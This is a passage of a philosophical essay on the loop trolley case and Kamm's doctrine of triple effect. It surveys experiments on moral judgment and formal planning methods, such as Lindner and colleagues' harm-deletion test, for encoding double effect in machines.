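In the third point, the rescuer turns the trolley and then tries to stop it from hitting the one person, though the five survive only if she fails. Her behavior may be consistent, but she has to count on her own failure, and people who approve of turning the trolley are probably not imagining anyone like her.

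In *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, S. Matthew Liao argues against the other two points. He imagines a party guest who is asked to pass a tray of nuts to his mortal enemy, who doesn't know that the nuts will kill him. The guest had no plan to kill anyone and has not looked for a way to. Passing the tray is polite, but in doing so he plainly intends his enemy's death. Liao adds that the guest would not try anything else if the enemy declined the nuts, yet he still intends the death when he passes the tray.

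These cases show that somebody can intend an effect without searching for means or being ready to try again. They do not prove that the bystander intends the collision, because she doesn't want it for its own sake, as the guest wants his enemy's death. But they remove Kamm's evidence that she doesn't intend it, so whether she does depends on whether Kamm has described the bystander's aim correctly.

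### Is being hit from the front a separate problem?

Liao doubts that the bystander has two separate aims, one to stop the trolley from hitting the five from the front and another to stop it from hitting them from behind. The trolley would be just as deadly from behind, and could even arrive sooner that way, so she has the same reason to prevent either collision. Much more plausibly, she wants to stop the trolley from hitting the five from any direction. The host in Kamm's party example does have two different concerns, having fun and having a clean house.

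Otsuka objects that if we leave out the fact that the trolley will hit the man, turning it does not eliminate or even reduce the danger to the five, whereas the party is still fun if we leave out the guests' indebtedness. In a variant of Kamm's, the trolley stops on the side track but presses a button that starts a wagon rolling towards the five, and the man's body stops the wagon. She considers this morally the same as the loop. Although the wagon is a different object from the trolley, Otsuka makes the same objection, since turning the trolley merely exchanges one threat for another that is equally grave.

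Pruss (2022) argues in *Triple effect, looping trolley and felix culpa* that the man's presence means the five are never in danger from behind, so the collision has no second threat to defeat. A bystander who had not yet noticed the man would think they were in such danger, but on seeing him she would learn that she was mistaken.

In a comment on this post, Harrison Lee pointed out that the same is true of the party. The host knows that her friends will clean up, so she is never at risk of a lasting mess either. Lee suggests that a defeater may be a fact that would count against the act if considered on its own, and in that sense the trolley's route back to the five could qualify. He also imagines a host whose friends feel so indebted that they never make a mess. It still seems wrong to say that he throws the party to make them feel indebted. I think most readers would agree that this answers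 Pruss's puzzle, but it leaves his other objection, which is close to Liao's. Nothing is particularly bad about a collision from the front, so avoiding one is a worthwhile aim only if it also means avoiding a collision altogether.

Norcross objects that threats could as easily be sorted by speed as by direction. Suppose a large man is about to cross the track well ahead of the trolley, and a bystander can speed the trolley up so that it hits him and stops before it reaches the five. Speeding it up removes the problem of the five being hit at the old speed and creates the problem of their being hit at a higher speed, which is then solved by the trolley hitting the man. By Kamm's reasoning, the bystander does not intend to hit him. Norcross suspects that most people who believe in moral rules against harming would object to speeding the trolley up. He thinks that the five face only one problem,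 the trolley.

### Counting on a harm without intending it

Even if the distinction fit the loop case, it might not matter morally. Liao imagines someone who invites a very rich friend to an expensive restaurant to have a good time with him. She would not go if she had to pay, but she knows he will be so pleased that he will insist on paying. She doesn't invite him in order to make him pay, yet she seems to be taking advantage of him, even if she has resolved to reach for the bill and refuse his first offer. Liao thinks the party host manipulates her friends in the same way, and that asking them to help would be more respectful.

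Kamm replies that the party guests only clear up a problem they cause themselves, so they leave the host no better off than if they had stayed away. This defence does not apply to the loop case. The man on the side track did nothing to send the trolley round behind the five, and the five are much better off because he is there.

Kamm also denies that the bystander treats the man as available for her purposes, as Quinn's direct agent does, because the bystander need not be willing to give the trolley the extra push. Liao's restaurant guest shows that a limit of this kind does not settle whether she treats him that way. Liao suggests a different reply for Quinn. Turning the trolley in the loop case could be direct agency and still be permissible, since Quinn only says that direct agency needs a stronger justification. But pushing a man off the bridge also kills one person to save five, so if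 saving five lives is enough to justify direct agency in the loop case, Quinn needs some other reason to forbid pushing him.

In *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect*, Masek (2010) uses Kamm's distinction but does not accept her whole view. He distinguishes effects that an agent intends from effects that motivate him, and argues that the difference matters because the permissibility of an action depends partly on how it forms the agent's character. He also defines intention strictly, so that someone intends an effect if and only if he has it as an end or believes that it is part of the causal sequence that will result in his end.

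If the host's end is an evening of fun, her friends' indebtedness comes too late to be part of the sequence leading to it, so it motivates her but she does not intend it. In another version of the party, the mess would spoil the fun unless somebody cleared it up, so the indebtedness is part of the sequence and, on Masek's definition, she intends it. In the loop case, the bystander's end is presumably that the five survive, and she believes that the collision will bring this about. So she intends the collision, though not the man's death, and the same is true of the bystander on the bridge. Masek's definition allows an agent to count on an effect without intending it, but it does not support Kamm's view of the loop case.

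### Triple effect as a rule about proportion

In a 2020 post called *Reducing Triple Effect to Double Effect*, Pruss tried to do without a third category by treating Kamm's principle as a reading of double effect's proportionality condition. He argues that when we weigh the good against the harm, we may include goods that nobody intends and that come about only through the unintended harm.

In Pruss's example, Alice's leg is trapped under a tree, and she will lose it unless you move the tree at once. Nearby, a hungry bear is about to eat Bob. If you move the tree, the bear will notice Carl and eat him instead. You can do nothing else for either man. If only Alice's leg counts in favour of acting, you may not move the tree, since a leg is not worth a life. Pruss thinks you may move it, because the loss of Carl saves Bob.

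Read literally, Mangan's condition on means might forbid this, because Bob's survival is a good effect that comes about through a bad one. Pruss's reading is more plausible if the condition concerns only the good the agent is trying to achieve, which here is Alice's leg. But the reduction is a way to weigh goods after we have decided what the agent intends, so it does not show that the bystander in the loop case doesn't intend the collision.

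Pruss adds that the intended good must not be trivial compared with the harm. You may not set the bear on Carl in order to pick up a penny. In an earlier post, from 2011, he imagines a dictator who will kill one prisoner and a cat unless you shoot a second prisoner. You fire at the second prisoner's shirt pocket, saying that you only wanted to see what a bullet hole looks like, that the death is a side effect, and that on balance the shooting saves a cat. Double effect would be nearly useless if it allowed this, since anyone can think of some minor good that pulling a trigger serves.

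The restriction is reasonable, but Kamm's treatment of the loop does not meet it. In the same post, Pruss says that a bystander who does not intend the man's body to absorb the trolley's energy can only intend to give the five a slightly longer life or a slightly better chance of survival. That trivializes the man's death, as the bullet hole does.

### Pushing the man because he will be hit

To use Kamm's distinction, the bystander on the bridge would also have to say that he pushed the heavy man because the trolley would hit him, not in order to make it hit him.

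If he has no other aim, he can't say this. Acting because of an effect requires a separate purpose, and the effect must remove an objection to pursuing it. Pushing the man does nothing for the five until the trolley hits him. Kamm says that giving the trolley an extra push to make it hit the man would clearly involve intending to hit him, and the same is true of shoving him into its path.

Kleingeld reaches the same result by looking at how an agent might reason. One of her bystanders in the loop case, Tili, turns the trolley to use the heavy man as a brake. Another, Manuela, refuses on principle to use people without their consent. She reasons that five will die if she leaves the switch alone and one will die if she throws it, so she throws it. She knows that the man's body will stop the trolley, but she does not treat it as a means in her reasoning. Kleingeld argues that nobody could reason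 like Manuela on the bridge. People would consider pushing the heavy man only because he can stop a trolley. If a thin man stood beside him, nobody would wonder whether to push both. An action that people can perform only by reasoning in a forbidden way is itself forbidden, so the push is wrong, while turning the trolley in the loop case may be permissible even for Tili.

Kleingeld's argument depends on how the choice is presented to the agent. Suppose the bridge has a trapdoor, and Manuela finds a button with a notice explaining that one person will die if she presses it and five will die if she doesn't. She can now reason exactly as she did at the switch, even if the notice also explains the trapdoor. Either it is permissible for her to press the button, or her way of reasoning was not enough to excuse her in the loop case.

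Otsuka uses a case of Derek Parfit's that falls between the loop case and the footbridge case. The bystander turns the trolley onto an empty loop, where it presses a lever that makes somebody fall from a bridge onto the track, and his body stops the trolley. Parfit reported that Kamm said in conversation that the bystander may do this. Otsuka doubts that anyone can distinguish the footbridge case from the various loop cases, and Kleingeld counts him among those who think it wrong to turn the trolley in the loop case.

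The bystander who pushes the man can also try to redescribe his aim. If he says that he only wanted to stretch his arms, Pruss's ban on trivial aims rules this out. But he might copy Kamm's description and say that the five were in danger from a trolley on a clear track, and that he removed that danger by pushing the man, because the track is no longer clear. This created a new danger, from a trolley on an obstructed track, which the collision then removed. Nobody would accept this, because escaping a trolley on a clear track is worth nothing to people who are about to be hit by one on an obstructed track. The same objection applies to Kamm, since escaping a trolley from the front is worth nothing to people who are about to be hit from behind.

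The bystander has a stronger case if his aim is worth something. Suppose Alice's leg is trapped on the far side of the bridge, the heavy man is blocking the way, and the bystander can reach her in time to save it only by tipping him over the railing. Saving a leg doesn't justify killing a man, but by the reasoning of the bear case, the bystander can also count the five lives that the collision will save. On the strict reading he intends only that the man be out of the way, so he intends neither the death nor the collision. The push, which saving five lives did not justify, is therefore justified once it also saves a leg. Pruss could still condemn it because throwing someone off a bridge gravely endangers him, and Quinn could call it eliminative agency, but both would be relying on other rules to forbid what triple effect permits.

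### A second way to disown a harm

Otsuka notes that his worries about triple effect resemble those raised by the excuse that an agent intended only to blow a man to bits, not to kill him. The two excuses deny different intentions, and an agent can use them together. On the strict reading, the bystander admits that he intends the collision but denies that he intends the death. A criterion of closeness is supposed to connect the death to the intended collision. If triple effect lets him deny that he intends the collision too, the criterion has no intended event to connect the death to. Quinn's definition then also fails, because it requires an intended involvement.

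Triple effect would not excuse everyone. The explorers in the cave light the fuse to get the man out of the opening, and removing him does not merely protect some separate aim. The terror bomber who wants only surrender has no such separate aim either. But a pilot might bomb a munitions factory to destroy it, knowing that the townspeople would rebuild it at once if they were not grieving for the children killed next door. Kamm discusses a bomber like this in her work on war. His aim is substantial, and he attacks because the children will die. He needs their deaths as much as the terror bomber needs his victims' deaths, though he can say that he only wants to destroy the factory.

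A planning program has a goal and effects that the plan does or does not need, but no category for effects that an agent counts on without intending them. If the goal in the loop case is that the five survive, the plan fails unless the trolley hits the one person on the side track, however the programmer describes the track. To get Kamm's result, the programmer would have to enter a different goal, that the trolley not hit the five from the front. The collision with the one would then be a side effect. But the program would also turn the trolley when the side track was empty, and it would count the plan as a success even though the trolley would come round the loop and kill the five.

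## Which description people use when they judge

A programmer choosing between two encodings of a trolley case could ask which one matches the way people see it. Researchers who build moral tests for machines often defend their tests in a similar way, pointing out that they agree with ordinary judgments. Psychologists have collected many such judgments, but it is harder to find out which description of the harm people had in mind when judging.

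### Four stories on a website

In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), Hauser, Cushman and colleagues analysed answers from about 5,000 visitors to the Moral Sense Test website. The visitors came from 120 countries, but English-speaking countries were heavily overrepresented. Each visitor judged three dilemmas and one control story, in which the agent could avoid a death without sacrificing anything. They excluded the 2.7 per cent of visitors who approved of that death. To keep one story from influencing the answer to another, they compared only each person's first answer.

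| Agent | What the agent does | Judged permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Denise | Turns a runaway train from five people towards one | 89% |
| Frank | Shoves a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the train | 11% |
| Ned | Turns the train onto a loop, where a man's body slows it | 56% |
| Oscar | Turns the train onto a loop, where a heavy object slows it and a man is standing in front of the object | 72% |

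Frank touches his victim and brings a new threat to him, while Denise redirects an existing threat. Hauser and colleagues wrote the stories of Ned and Oscar to remove these differences. Both men throw a switch that saves five people and kills one man, but only Ned needs the train to hit the man.

People judged Ned more harshly, which suggests that the difference between means and side effects matters to them. But the gap is 16 points, about a fifth of the gap between Denise and Frank, so most of the resistance to the push probably has other causes. A small majority also thought Ned's act was permissible. The same website is the source of the near-even split on a loop case that Otsuka contrasts with the opinion of most moral philosophers.

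The percentages also vary with the sample and the question, though the ranking of the switch above the push is much more stable. Only 11 per cent of these visitors accepted the push, against 51 per cent in the 42-country survey by Awad and colleagues. Otsuka also mentions a BBC poll in which about 77 per cent of 14,000 people said that one *should* turn the trolley in the switch case, while about 90 per cent on the Moral Sense Test made the weaker claim that turning it was *permissible*.

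After judging the stories, people explained two of their answers in writing. Most could not give a reason that accounted for their judgments. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment*, tested three principles in this way: that harmful actions are worse than harmful omissions, that harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, and that harm by physical contact is worse than harm without it. People generally cited the principles about action and contact in their explanations, but not the one about means. So researchers have to infer which description of the harm people used from the pattern of their answers, rather than by asking them.

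### Mikhail's act trees

John Mikhail, one of Hauser's co-authors, proposes that people unconsciously represent an action as an act tree, which shows what the agent does by doing something else. In the switch case, the bystander turns the trolley by throwing the switch, and saves the five by turning the trolley. These acts form the main chain leading to the goal. He also kills the workman by turning the trolley, but he doesn't save anyone by killing him, so the killing goes on a side branch.

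Mikhail then applies two rules he takes from law. One forbids intentional battery, meaning harmful or offensive contact without consent. The other is a version of double effect that also requires that no morally better alternative exists. In the footbridge case, the battery is on the main chain, because the bystander stops the trolley by having it hit the man.

Mikhail's use of battery instead of killing has an advantage similar to that of Quinn's approach. The contact can be a battery even if the man survives, so Mikhail doesn't have to show that the bystander intends a death. Even on the strict reading, the bystander's plan requires a collision.

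But someone still has to decide how to draw the tree, and three different trees are consistent with the same push. In one, the main chain runs from pushing the man, to the trolley hitting him, to the trolley stopping, and his death is on a side branch. In another, the trolley kills him and thereby stops, so his death is on the main chain. A determined defender of the push could draw a third, in which the main chain contains only a heavy obstacle on the track, and the fact that the obstacle is a man goes on a side branch along with the battery.

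Simon Fitzpatrick makes a similar complaint. Mikhail describes his cases in detail and marks which links in the tree the agent intends and which the agent only knows about. But Mikhail stipulates these labels and gives no general principle for deciding whether a person intends an effect.

Levine, Leslie and Mikhail (2018), in *The Mental Representation of Human Action*, treat the choice of tree as something that experiments can settle. Their method generates new experiments to find out how people represent a given action, and they suggest that act trees could be useful in robotics and artificial intelligence. This improves on drawing whichever tree gives the expected verdict. If people consistently put the death on the main chain, a programmer has evidence about how they see the push, but no argument that they see it correctly. A critic like Hart or Bennett could say that people treat as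 one two things that are separate in the plan.

### What each account predicts

Fitzpatrick tries to infer the description from people's verdicts. He treats the philosophers' accounts as theories of how people judge and looks for cases where the accounts predict different verdicts. He starts with the strict reading. If people combined it with double effect, they should find the push as acceptable as the switch, since the bystander who pushes the man needs his body but not his injury. They don't, so either they don't use double effect or they combine it with a different reading.

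He then compares three other theories: William FitzPatrick's criterion of constitution, Masek's causal-sequence definition of intention, and Quinn's direct agency, reduced to whether the agent needs to involve the victim.

To separate them, he adapts a loop case in which the trolley is heading for a bus with five people trapped inside, and a car on the side track, with one person trapped in it, will stop the trolley. In one version the car would stop the trolley even if it were empty, and in the other it would do so only with the person's weight in it. He adds a case of Mikhail's with the same structure as Oscar's. The table gives the verdict each theory predicts if double effect guides people's judgments.

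| Case | Constitution | Masek's definition | Direct agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car would stop the trolley even if empty | Forbidden | Forbidden | May be permitted |
| Car needs the person's weight | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Man stands in front of a heavy object | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |

Most of Mikhail's participants permitted the act in the last case, which counts against Masek's definition as Fitzpatrick applies it. But Fitzpatrick's prediction assumes that the harm to the man is part of the sequence because the train hits him before it reaches the object. By Masek's own test, the agent does not intend the harm, because the object would slow the train even if the man jumped clear. Masek's account therefore permits the act too. Fitzpatrick's prediction depends partly on how he draws the causal chain, which is the same difficulty he found in Mikhail.

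An experiment by Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich gives clearer evidence against the criterion of constitution. A trolley is about to hit a bus with ten people inside, and can only be turned onto a side track, where it will hit a bus holding two. The side track loops back towards the ten in only one version of the case. People generally approved of turning the trolley in both versions, with no significant difference. Waldmann and Dieterich took this as evidence against double effect, because they thought the two victims in the loop version were a means. Fitzpatrick replies that the bus stops the trolley, and an empty bus would presumably stop it too. Quinn's account therefore permits turning the trolley in both versions, but the criterion of constitution forbids it in the loop version if crushing an occupied bus constitutes hurting the people in it.

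Waldmann and his colleagues prefer a different explanation, intervention myopia. When an agent acts on the threat, as at the switch, people attend to those it was about to kill and partly discount those it will now hit. When the agent acts on a victim, as on the bridge, the harm to that victim is harder to ignore. In an experiment with Alex Wiegmann, Waldmann described a runaway train whose only passenger is standing near the brake lever but doesn't know how to use it. If the controllers send another train into his, the impact will throw him against the lever, which will stop the train and kill him. People rated this plan highly, although it works only if his body hits the lever. All three theories have difficulty explaining this result.

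### The man called a heavy object

The evidence from loop cases is mixed. Mikhail's participants, like those of Hauser and colleagues, were less willing to use the man to slow the train than to hit him on the way to the object. Joshua Greene and colleagues found no significant difference in their versions of the same two cases. They attributed the earlier difference to the original wording, which called the man a heavy object in the case where his body slows the train but not in the other.

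Fitzpatrick suggests that the phrase "heavy object" may simply have made the man's causal role easier to notice. Either explanation matters for the closeness problem, because the experimenters chose how to describe the man before anyone judged the act. Their phrase names the feature the plan needs and leaves out that he is a person. People who read it objected more to hitting him, although redescription is supposed to make such an act sound more acceptable. Perhaps they noticed that the agent was treating a man as a thing.

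In a later experiment, Liao and colleagues told participants explicitly that the trolley would go round the loop and kill the five if it did not hit the bystander. Participants were still generally inclined to permit the act, which counts against Quinn's account as a theory of ordinary judgment. They were more inclined to permit it just after reading the switch case than just after reading the footbridge case. Fitzpatrick concludes that Quinn's account fits the results better than the other two, but that the evidence is not enough to choose between it and intervention myopia.

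Greene thinks people overlook side effects because an automatic system in the mind checks plans for harm but follows only the main causal chain, so it misses harm on a branch. If he is right, act trees may describe people's judgments well without giving anyone a reason to trust those judgments. A defender of double effect would answer that people can notice a morally important difference without being able to explain it, which fits the experiments on justification.

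### When the verdict comes first

In the account so far, people work out what the agent intends and then judge him. The philosopher Gilbert Harman noticed in the 1970s that the moral judgment may instead affect whether people call an act intentional. We say that a sniper who kills a distant soldier with a lucky shot did so intentionally, but we don't say that someone who tries to roll a six and succeeds did so intentionally. Harman thought this was because killing is wrong and rolling a six is not.

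Joshua Knobe tested a related idea in 2003 with a story about a company chairman. To make money, the chairman approves a programme that he knows will harm the environment, and he says he doesn't care about the harm. Most people said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, and the chairman cared just as little, most people said he did not help it intentionally. Other researchers have reproduced this result, known as the side-effect effect, many times, though they disagree about its explanation.

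The harm in the first story and the help in the second are both side effects by the definitions of double effect, because the company would make the same profit without either. Yet people used the word "intentionally" only for the harm. The ordinary use of the word may therefore fail McIntyre's requirement that the line between intended and foreseen effects not depend on whether the act is permissible.

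In *Action trees and moral judgment*, Knobe reports experiments that appear to show that moral judgments can also change how people represent the act tree. If so, a programmer who found out which tree people have in mind would not always get a description free of moral judgment. Some people might have put a death on the main chain because they already thought the act was wrong, as Delaney's backsolver does on purpose.

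Two replies weaken this objection. Fitzpatrick points out that moral judgments could influence what people call intentional while judgments about intention also influence moral verdicts, and that the judgments people state may come from a different process than the unconscious ones Mikhail describes. Harman distinguishes doing something intentionally from intending it. His sniper knows that the shot will reveal his presence to the enemy, and reveals it intentionally, but does not intend to. Knobe asked whether the chairman acted intentionally, whereas double effect depends on what the agent intends.

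Suppose a researcher builds a test from people's answers to whether a robot harmed someone intentionally. Many people will probably say yes even when the robot's plan did not need the harm, so the test will treat side effects as means. She can avoid this by asking whether the plan would have worked without the harm, but the answers will then reflect the distinction she has already defined, which people may not use when they judge.

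Experiments can still show that an encoding is a poor model of ordinary judgment. An encoding that treats the push and the switch alike fails to predict what most people say, even if a philosopher could defend it well. But according to Fitzpatrick, a psychological theory has to describe how people attribute intentions, whether or not they do so correctly, so matching people's judgments does not settle which description the doctrine ought to use. A program that followed the majority on the Moral Sense Test would let Ned turn the train, although his plan uses the man as a means. Its builder would have to choose between the majority's verdict and the rule that was supposed to explain it.

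## Planners that test a plan by deleting the harm

A builder who follows the rule rather than the majority needs a way to find the means in a plan. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) gives a formal procedure, which deletes the harm from the effects of the plan's actions and checks whether the plan still reaches its goal. If it doesn't, the harm is a means, and otherwise it is a side effect. This harm-deletion test turns the strict reading into a calculation, and it closely matches Masek's check for whether an agent intends an effect.

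### Moral values for facts and actions

Lindner and colleagues start from the same kind of planning problem as the household robot's and add events that happen by themselves at set times, such as a trolley advancing along a track. They also let an effect depend on a condition, so the advancing trolley kills the five only if it is still heading for them.

They then assign a number to every fact and every action the agent can choose. Negative numbers mean morally bad, zero means neutral and positive numbers mean good. In their version of the switch case, the five being alive is worth 5 and their being dead is worth −5. The workman being alive is worth 1 and his being dead is worth −1. Pulling the lever is worth zero.

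The programmer chooses these numbers, and they need not be consistent. An action can be worth zero even if all its effects are bad. Lindner and colleagues allow this because some moral theories judge acts apart from their effects. They leave it "to the modeler" to enforce consistency where it is wanted.

### Running the plan without the harm

To find out whether a plan needs an effect, we have to run the plan without it. The ordinary rules of planning often prevent this, because a sequence that contains an impossible action does not count as a plan. If smashing the piggy bank does not loosen the coin, for example, the robot cannot take the coin. Lindner and colleagues therefore let the agent skip any action whose preconditions do not hold in these tests and carry on with the rest. The robot smashes the bank, skips taking the coin and ends up without it, which shows that the loose coin was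 a means.

Deleting an effect is a more drastic change than it looks, because it alters what an action does, not the situation in which the agent acts. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) defines several ways to alter a planning problem, by changing one fact of the starting state, the goal, or the preconditions of one action. It leaves out changes to an action's effects, which the harm-deletion test requires.

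In a 2018 workshop version of their paper, Lindner and colleagues explain why they think the test must be counterfactual. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had proposed a simpler definition in 2017, on which one effect is a means to another if an action requires the first effect and a later action causes the second. Suppose a robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob before Alice. Serving Bob requires that he want tea, so by the 2017 definition his wanting tea is a means to Alice's having tea. But if we delete that effect, Alice still gets her tea.

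Deciding what to delete is harder when several actions produce the same effect. If a robot switches on a lamp and also lights a candle, the room stays bright unless we delete the light from both actions. But if the robot presses a toggle switch twice, the lamp's final state changes only if we delete just one press. Lindner and colleagues therefore try every combination of deletions.

### The definitions

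Their definition of a means has two parts. A fact is a means to a goal fact in a given plan if and only if:

1. The goal fact holds in the plan's final state.
2. There is some subset of the plan's actions such that, once we delete the first fact from the effects of those actions, the plan ends in a state where the goal fact does not hold.

A plan satisfies the *do-no-instrumental-harm principle* if and only if no negative-value fact that holds in its final state is a means to a goal fact.

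A plan satisfies the *principle of double effect* if and only if all of these conditions hold:

1. No action in the plan has a negative value.
2. At least one goal fact has a positive value.
3. No goal fact has a negative value.
4. The plan satisfies the do-no-instrumental-harm principle.
5. The values of all the facts in the final state add up to more than zero.

These conditions follow Mangan's list fairly closely, but the last is a rough substitute for proportion. It adds up the value of everything in the final state, including facts that the plan does not affect. Suppose a plan saves one person and kills five as a side effect. The total is 1 − 5 = −4, and the plan fails. If the programmer adds a variable for ten passengers on another train, all alive and worth 10 together, the total rises to 6 and the plan passes.

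The do-no-instrumental-harm principle also covers only harm that still exists at the end of the plan. In Bennett's story about the bomber, a miracle brings the civilians back to life after the surrender. The plan passes because no one is dead in the final state, even if the enemy surrendered only because the civilians were dead. Lindner and colleagues mention a remedy for their separate do-no-harm principle, which forbids any final harm that the agent could have avoided by leaving out part of the plan. The programmer can add a fact that becomes true when the harm happens and stays true forever. This does not work for instrumental harm. The surrender depends on the deaths, not on the permanent record of them, so the enemy still surrenders if we delete the record, and the test classifies the recorded harm as a side effect.

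The definitions do handle harm that was going to happen anyway. Lindner and colleagues construct an abstract plan whose harm would have occurred even if the agent had done nothing, so the plan satisfies the do-no-harm principle. But it violates the do-no-instrumental-harm principle because it relies on the harm occurring at an earlier stage. Defenders of double effect should welcome this result, since they would forbid killing a man for his organs even if he was about to die.

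### One push, two encodings

In the published encoding of the footbridge case, a single variable describes the heavy man as either `onBridge` or `deadOnTrack`. Pushing him changes the value from `onBridge` to `deadOnTrack`. When the trolley advances, the five die if the man is still on the bridge. The goal is for the five to be alive.

If we delete `deadOnTrack` from the effects of the push, the man's variable keeps its old value, so he is still on the bridge when the trolley comes. The five die and the goal fails. His death is therefore a means, and the do-no-instrumental-harm principle forbids the plan. In the switch case, the workman's death has its own variable, and deleting the death leaves the five alive, so the principle permits pulling the lever.

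These are the verdicts that defenders of double effect want. But a programmer can describe the same push with one variable for where the man is and another for whether he is alive. Lindner and colleagues do not discuss this split encoding. The table's results for it come from applying their definitions by hand, with the same values for life and death.

| | Published encoding | Split encoding |
|---|---|---|
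| The man at the start | `onBridge` | On the bridge, alive |
| What the push changes | He becomes `deadOnTrack` | His place becomes the track, and he becomes dead |
| When the trolley advances | The five die if he is `onBridge` | The five die if his place is the bridge |
| Harmful fact, worth −1 | `deadOnTrack` | Dead |
| Outcome with that fact deleted | He is on the bridge and the five die | He is alive on the track and the five live |
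| His death is | A means | A side effect |

In the split encoding, the man's being on the track is a means, because deleting it leaves him on the bridge and the five die. But being on the track has a value of zero, so it is not a harm. The only harmful fact in the final state is his death, which the plan does not need, so the plan satisfies the do-no-instrumental-harm principle. Apart from the values, both encodings make the same predictions about what happens if the bystander pushes the man and if he does not.

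The split encoding has the push kill the man, when really the trolley does. We can correct this by having the push only move him and the advancing trolley kill him if he is on the track. But the formal definition deletes effects only from actions in the plan, and a plan contains only the agent's own actions. Taken literally, this means that no harm done by a trolley could be a means, so an agent could escape the principle by leaving the killing to an event. Lindner and colleagues probably do not intend this. Their 2018 text at first defines a means as an effect of the agent's actions or of events, and their discussion of the switch case makes sense only if we can delete a death that the trolley causes. Both readings give the same result here, because the five survive whether we delete the death from the trolley's effects, which leaves a living man on the track, or have nothing to delete.

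The split encoding thus reproduces the excuse that the man "was only moved". That excuse depends on the possibility that the man is alive on the track, and the published encoding blocks it because its variables cannot describe that state.

### The value of the push

Under the full principle of double effect, the program still rejects the push in the split encoding, because the principle's first condition excludes any plan that contains a bad act. Lindner and colleagues assume that pushing is "inherently morally bad" and give it a value of −1.

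In the published encoding, the push is impermissible for two reasons: pushing is bad, and the man's death is a means. In the split encoding, only the badness of pushing remains. If we change its value to zero, the plan passes every condition. The goal is good, nothing bad is part of the plan, the death is a side effect, and the final state is worth 5 − 1 = 4. Rejecting the plan in the split encoding therefore depends entirely on the value the programmer gave to pushing before anyone examined the plan.

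Someone who thinks that shoving people violates their rights may reasonably enter −1, and Mangan's first condition is independent of his others. But the contrast between the switch and the footbridge was supposed to show why using a death as a means matters, and it cannot show that if the program would reject the push whether or not the death is a means.

### How much work the test takes

Lindner and colleagues also ask how hard it is for a computer to check a plan against each principle. To check that no action is bad, the computer only has to read through the plan once. Checking the do-no-instrumental-harm principle is co-NP-complete. This means that one example, a harm and a set of deletions that makes the plan fail, is enough to show quickly that a plan is impermissible, but nobody knows a method that can always show quickly that a plan is permissible. The obvious method is to try every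 set of deletions. If 20 actions each produce the harmful fact, there are 1,048,575 sets to try.

| Principle | Difficulty of checking a plan |
|---|---|
| No bad actions | Polynomial time |
| Do no harm | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarianism | PSPACE-complete |

The hardness proofs encode logical puzzles as plans. For the do-no-harm principle, the plan contains one action for each true-or-false variable in a formula, and omitting the action makes the variable false. The agent can avoid the harm if and only if some combination of omissions makes the formula true, so anyone who could always check such plans quickly could also solve the puzzles quickly. The proof for instrumental harm deletes effects instead of omitting actions. Double effect is no harder to check, because its other conditions are easy to check. Checking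 a plan against utilitarianism is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as a co-NP-complete problem and probably harder. The computer has to compare the plan's outcome with every state the agent could have reached, which is as difficult as planning itself.

In *Moral Planning*, a student project at Freiburg, Benninger (2018) wrote a planner that searches for plans satisfying the do-no-harm principle. It checks each candidate by simulating every shorter plan that leaves out some of the candidate's actions. If an unfinished plan has caused avoidable harm, the planner gives it a penalty that delays it in the search, rather than discarding it, because a later action may undo the harm. The planner also saves computation by storing the states that the shortened plans reach.

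The computation is trivial for the trolley cases, since each has one harm and one action or event that causes it. These plans are hard to judge because of how the cases are encoded, so a faster computer would not change the two answers.

### Merging the harm with what the plan needs

One remedy is to require programmers to enter a harm and the useful fact closest to it as a single fact, as the published encoding does, so that no deletion can separate them. This in effect builds a criterion of closeness into the variables. A familiar objection is that the same treatment also forbids the bystander at the switch from diverting the trolley.

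We can show this just by renaming the values in the published footbridge encoding. Suppose one variable describes the trolley's route and has the values "main track" and "side track, workman dead". Throwing the switch changes the first value to the second, and the five die if the trolley is still on the main track when it advances. Deleting "side track, workman dead" leaves the trolley on the main track, where it kills the five. The workman's death therefore counts as a means, and the principle forbids throwing the switch. This encoding is clumsy, but it correctly predicts who dies whether or not the bystander throws the switch.

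Allowing exactly one variable for each person or object rules out the merged switch, because the trolley's route and the workman's death are facts about different things. But it does not guarantee the desired verdict on the bridge, even though the heavy man's place and his death are facts about the same man. His variable can have three values: on the bridge, alive on the track and dead on the track. The push puts him on the track alive, and the trolley kills him there. If we delete his death from the trolley's effects, he is alive on the track and the five survive, so his death is again a side effect. This encoding follows the story more faithfully than the published one, in which the push kills him directly.

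Merging facts about one person into a single variable, as we could still do with the man's fall and his death, can also make the principle forbid rescues that do only slight harm. Suppose a robot has to move an unconscious man out of a doorway so that five people can escape a fire, and it bruises his arm in the process. If the variable for the unconscious man has only the values "in the doorway" and "moved aside, bruised", deleting the bruise leaves him in the doorway and the five die. The bruise then counts as a means, and the do-no-instrumental-harm principle forbids the rescue however slight the bruise is, because any negative value is enough.

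### Declaring acts bad in advance

Another remedy is to deliberately mark certain acts as bad before planning begins, as the value of −1 does for the push. The programmer then does not have to decide what belongs to the means, and how she divides up the effects makes no difference.

Other planning research relies on this approach. In *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2020) discuss a robot that wants Frank, an elderly man, to exercise. It can beg him, or it can lie that its owners will scrap it if he does not stay healthy. They stipulate that begging is neutral and lying is bad. When a user asks why the robot should beg rather than lie, the system answers that the lying plan is impermissible because lying to Frank is bad. This answer accurately reports what the programmers entered but gives the user no other reason.

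Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) describe a later system in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*. It applies the rule against bad acts by removing those acts from the planning problem, so the planner cannot choose them.

*Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) uses a language model to do some of the labelling. The user supplies a planning problem and general principles such as beneficence or privacy, and the model drafts rules for the situation. Each rule names features that count for or against an action, such as dishonesty. The user corrects the rules and gives each feature a weight from 1 to 5, which the system converts into action costs. In an earlier evaluation of the method, the model successfully generated the planning code 82.2 per cent of the time, a result Zhong and colleagues call promising but "not exceptional".

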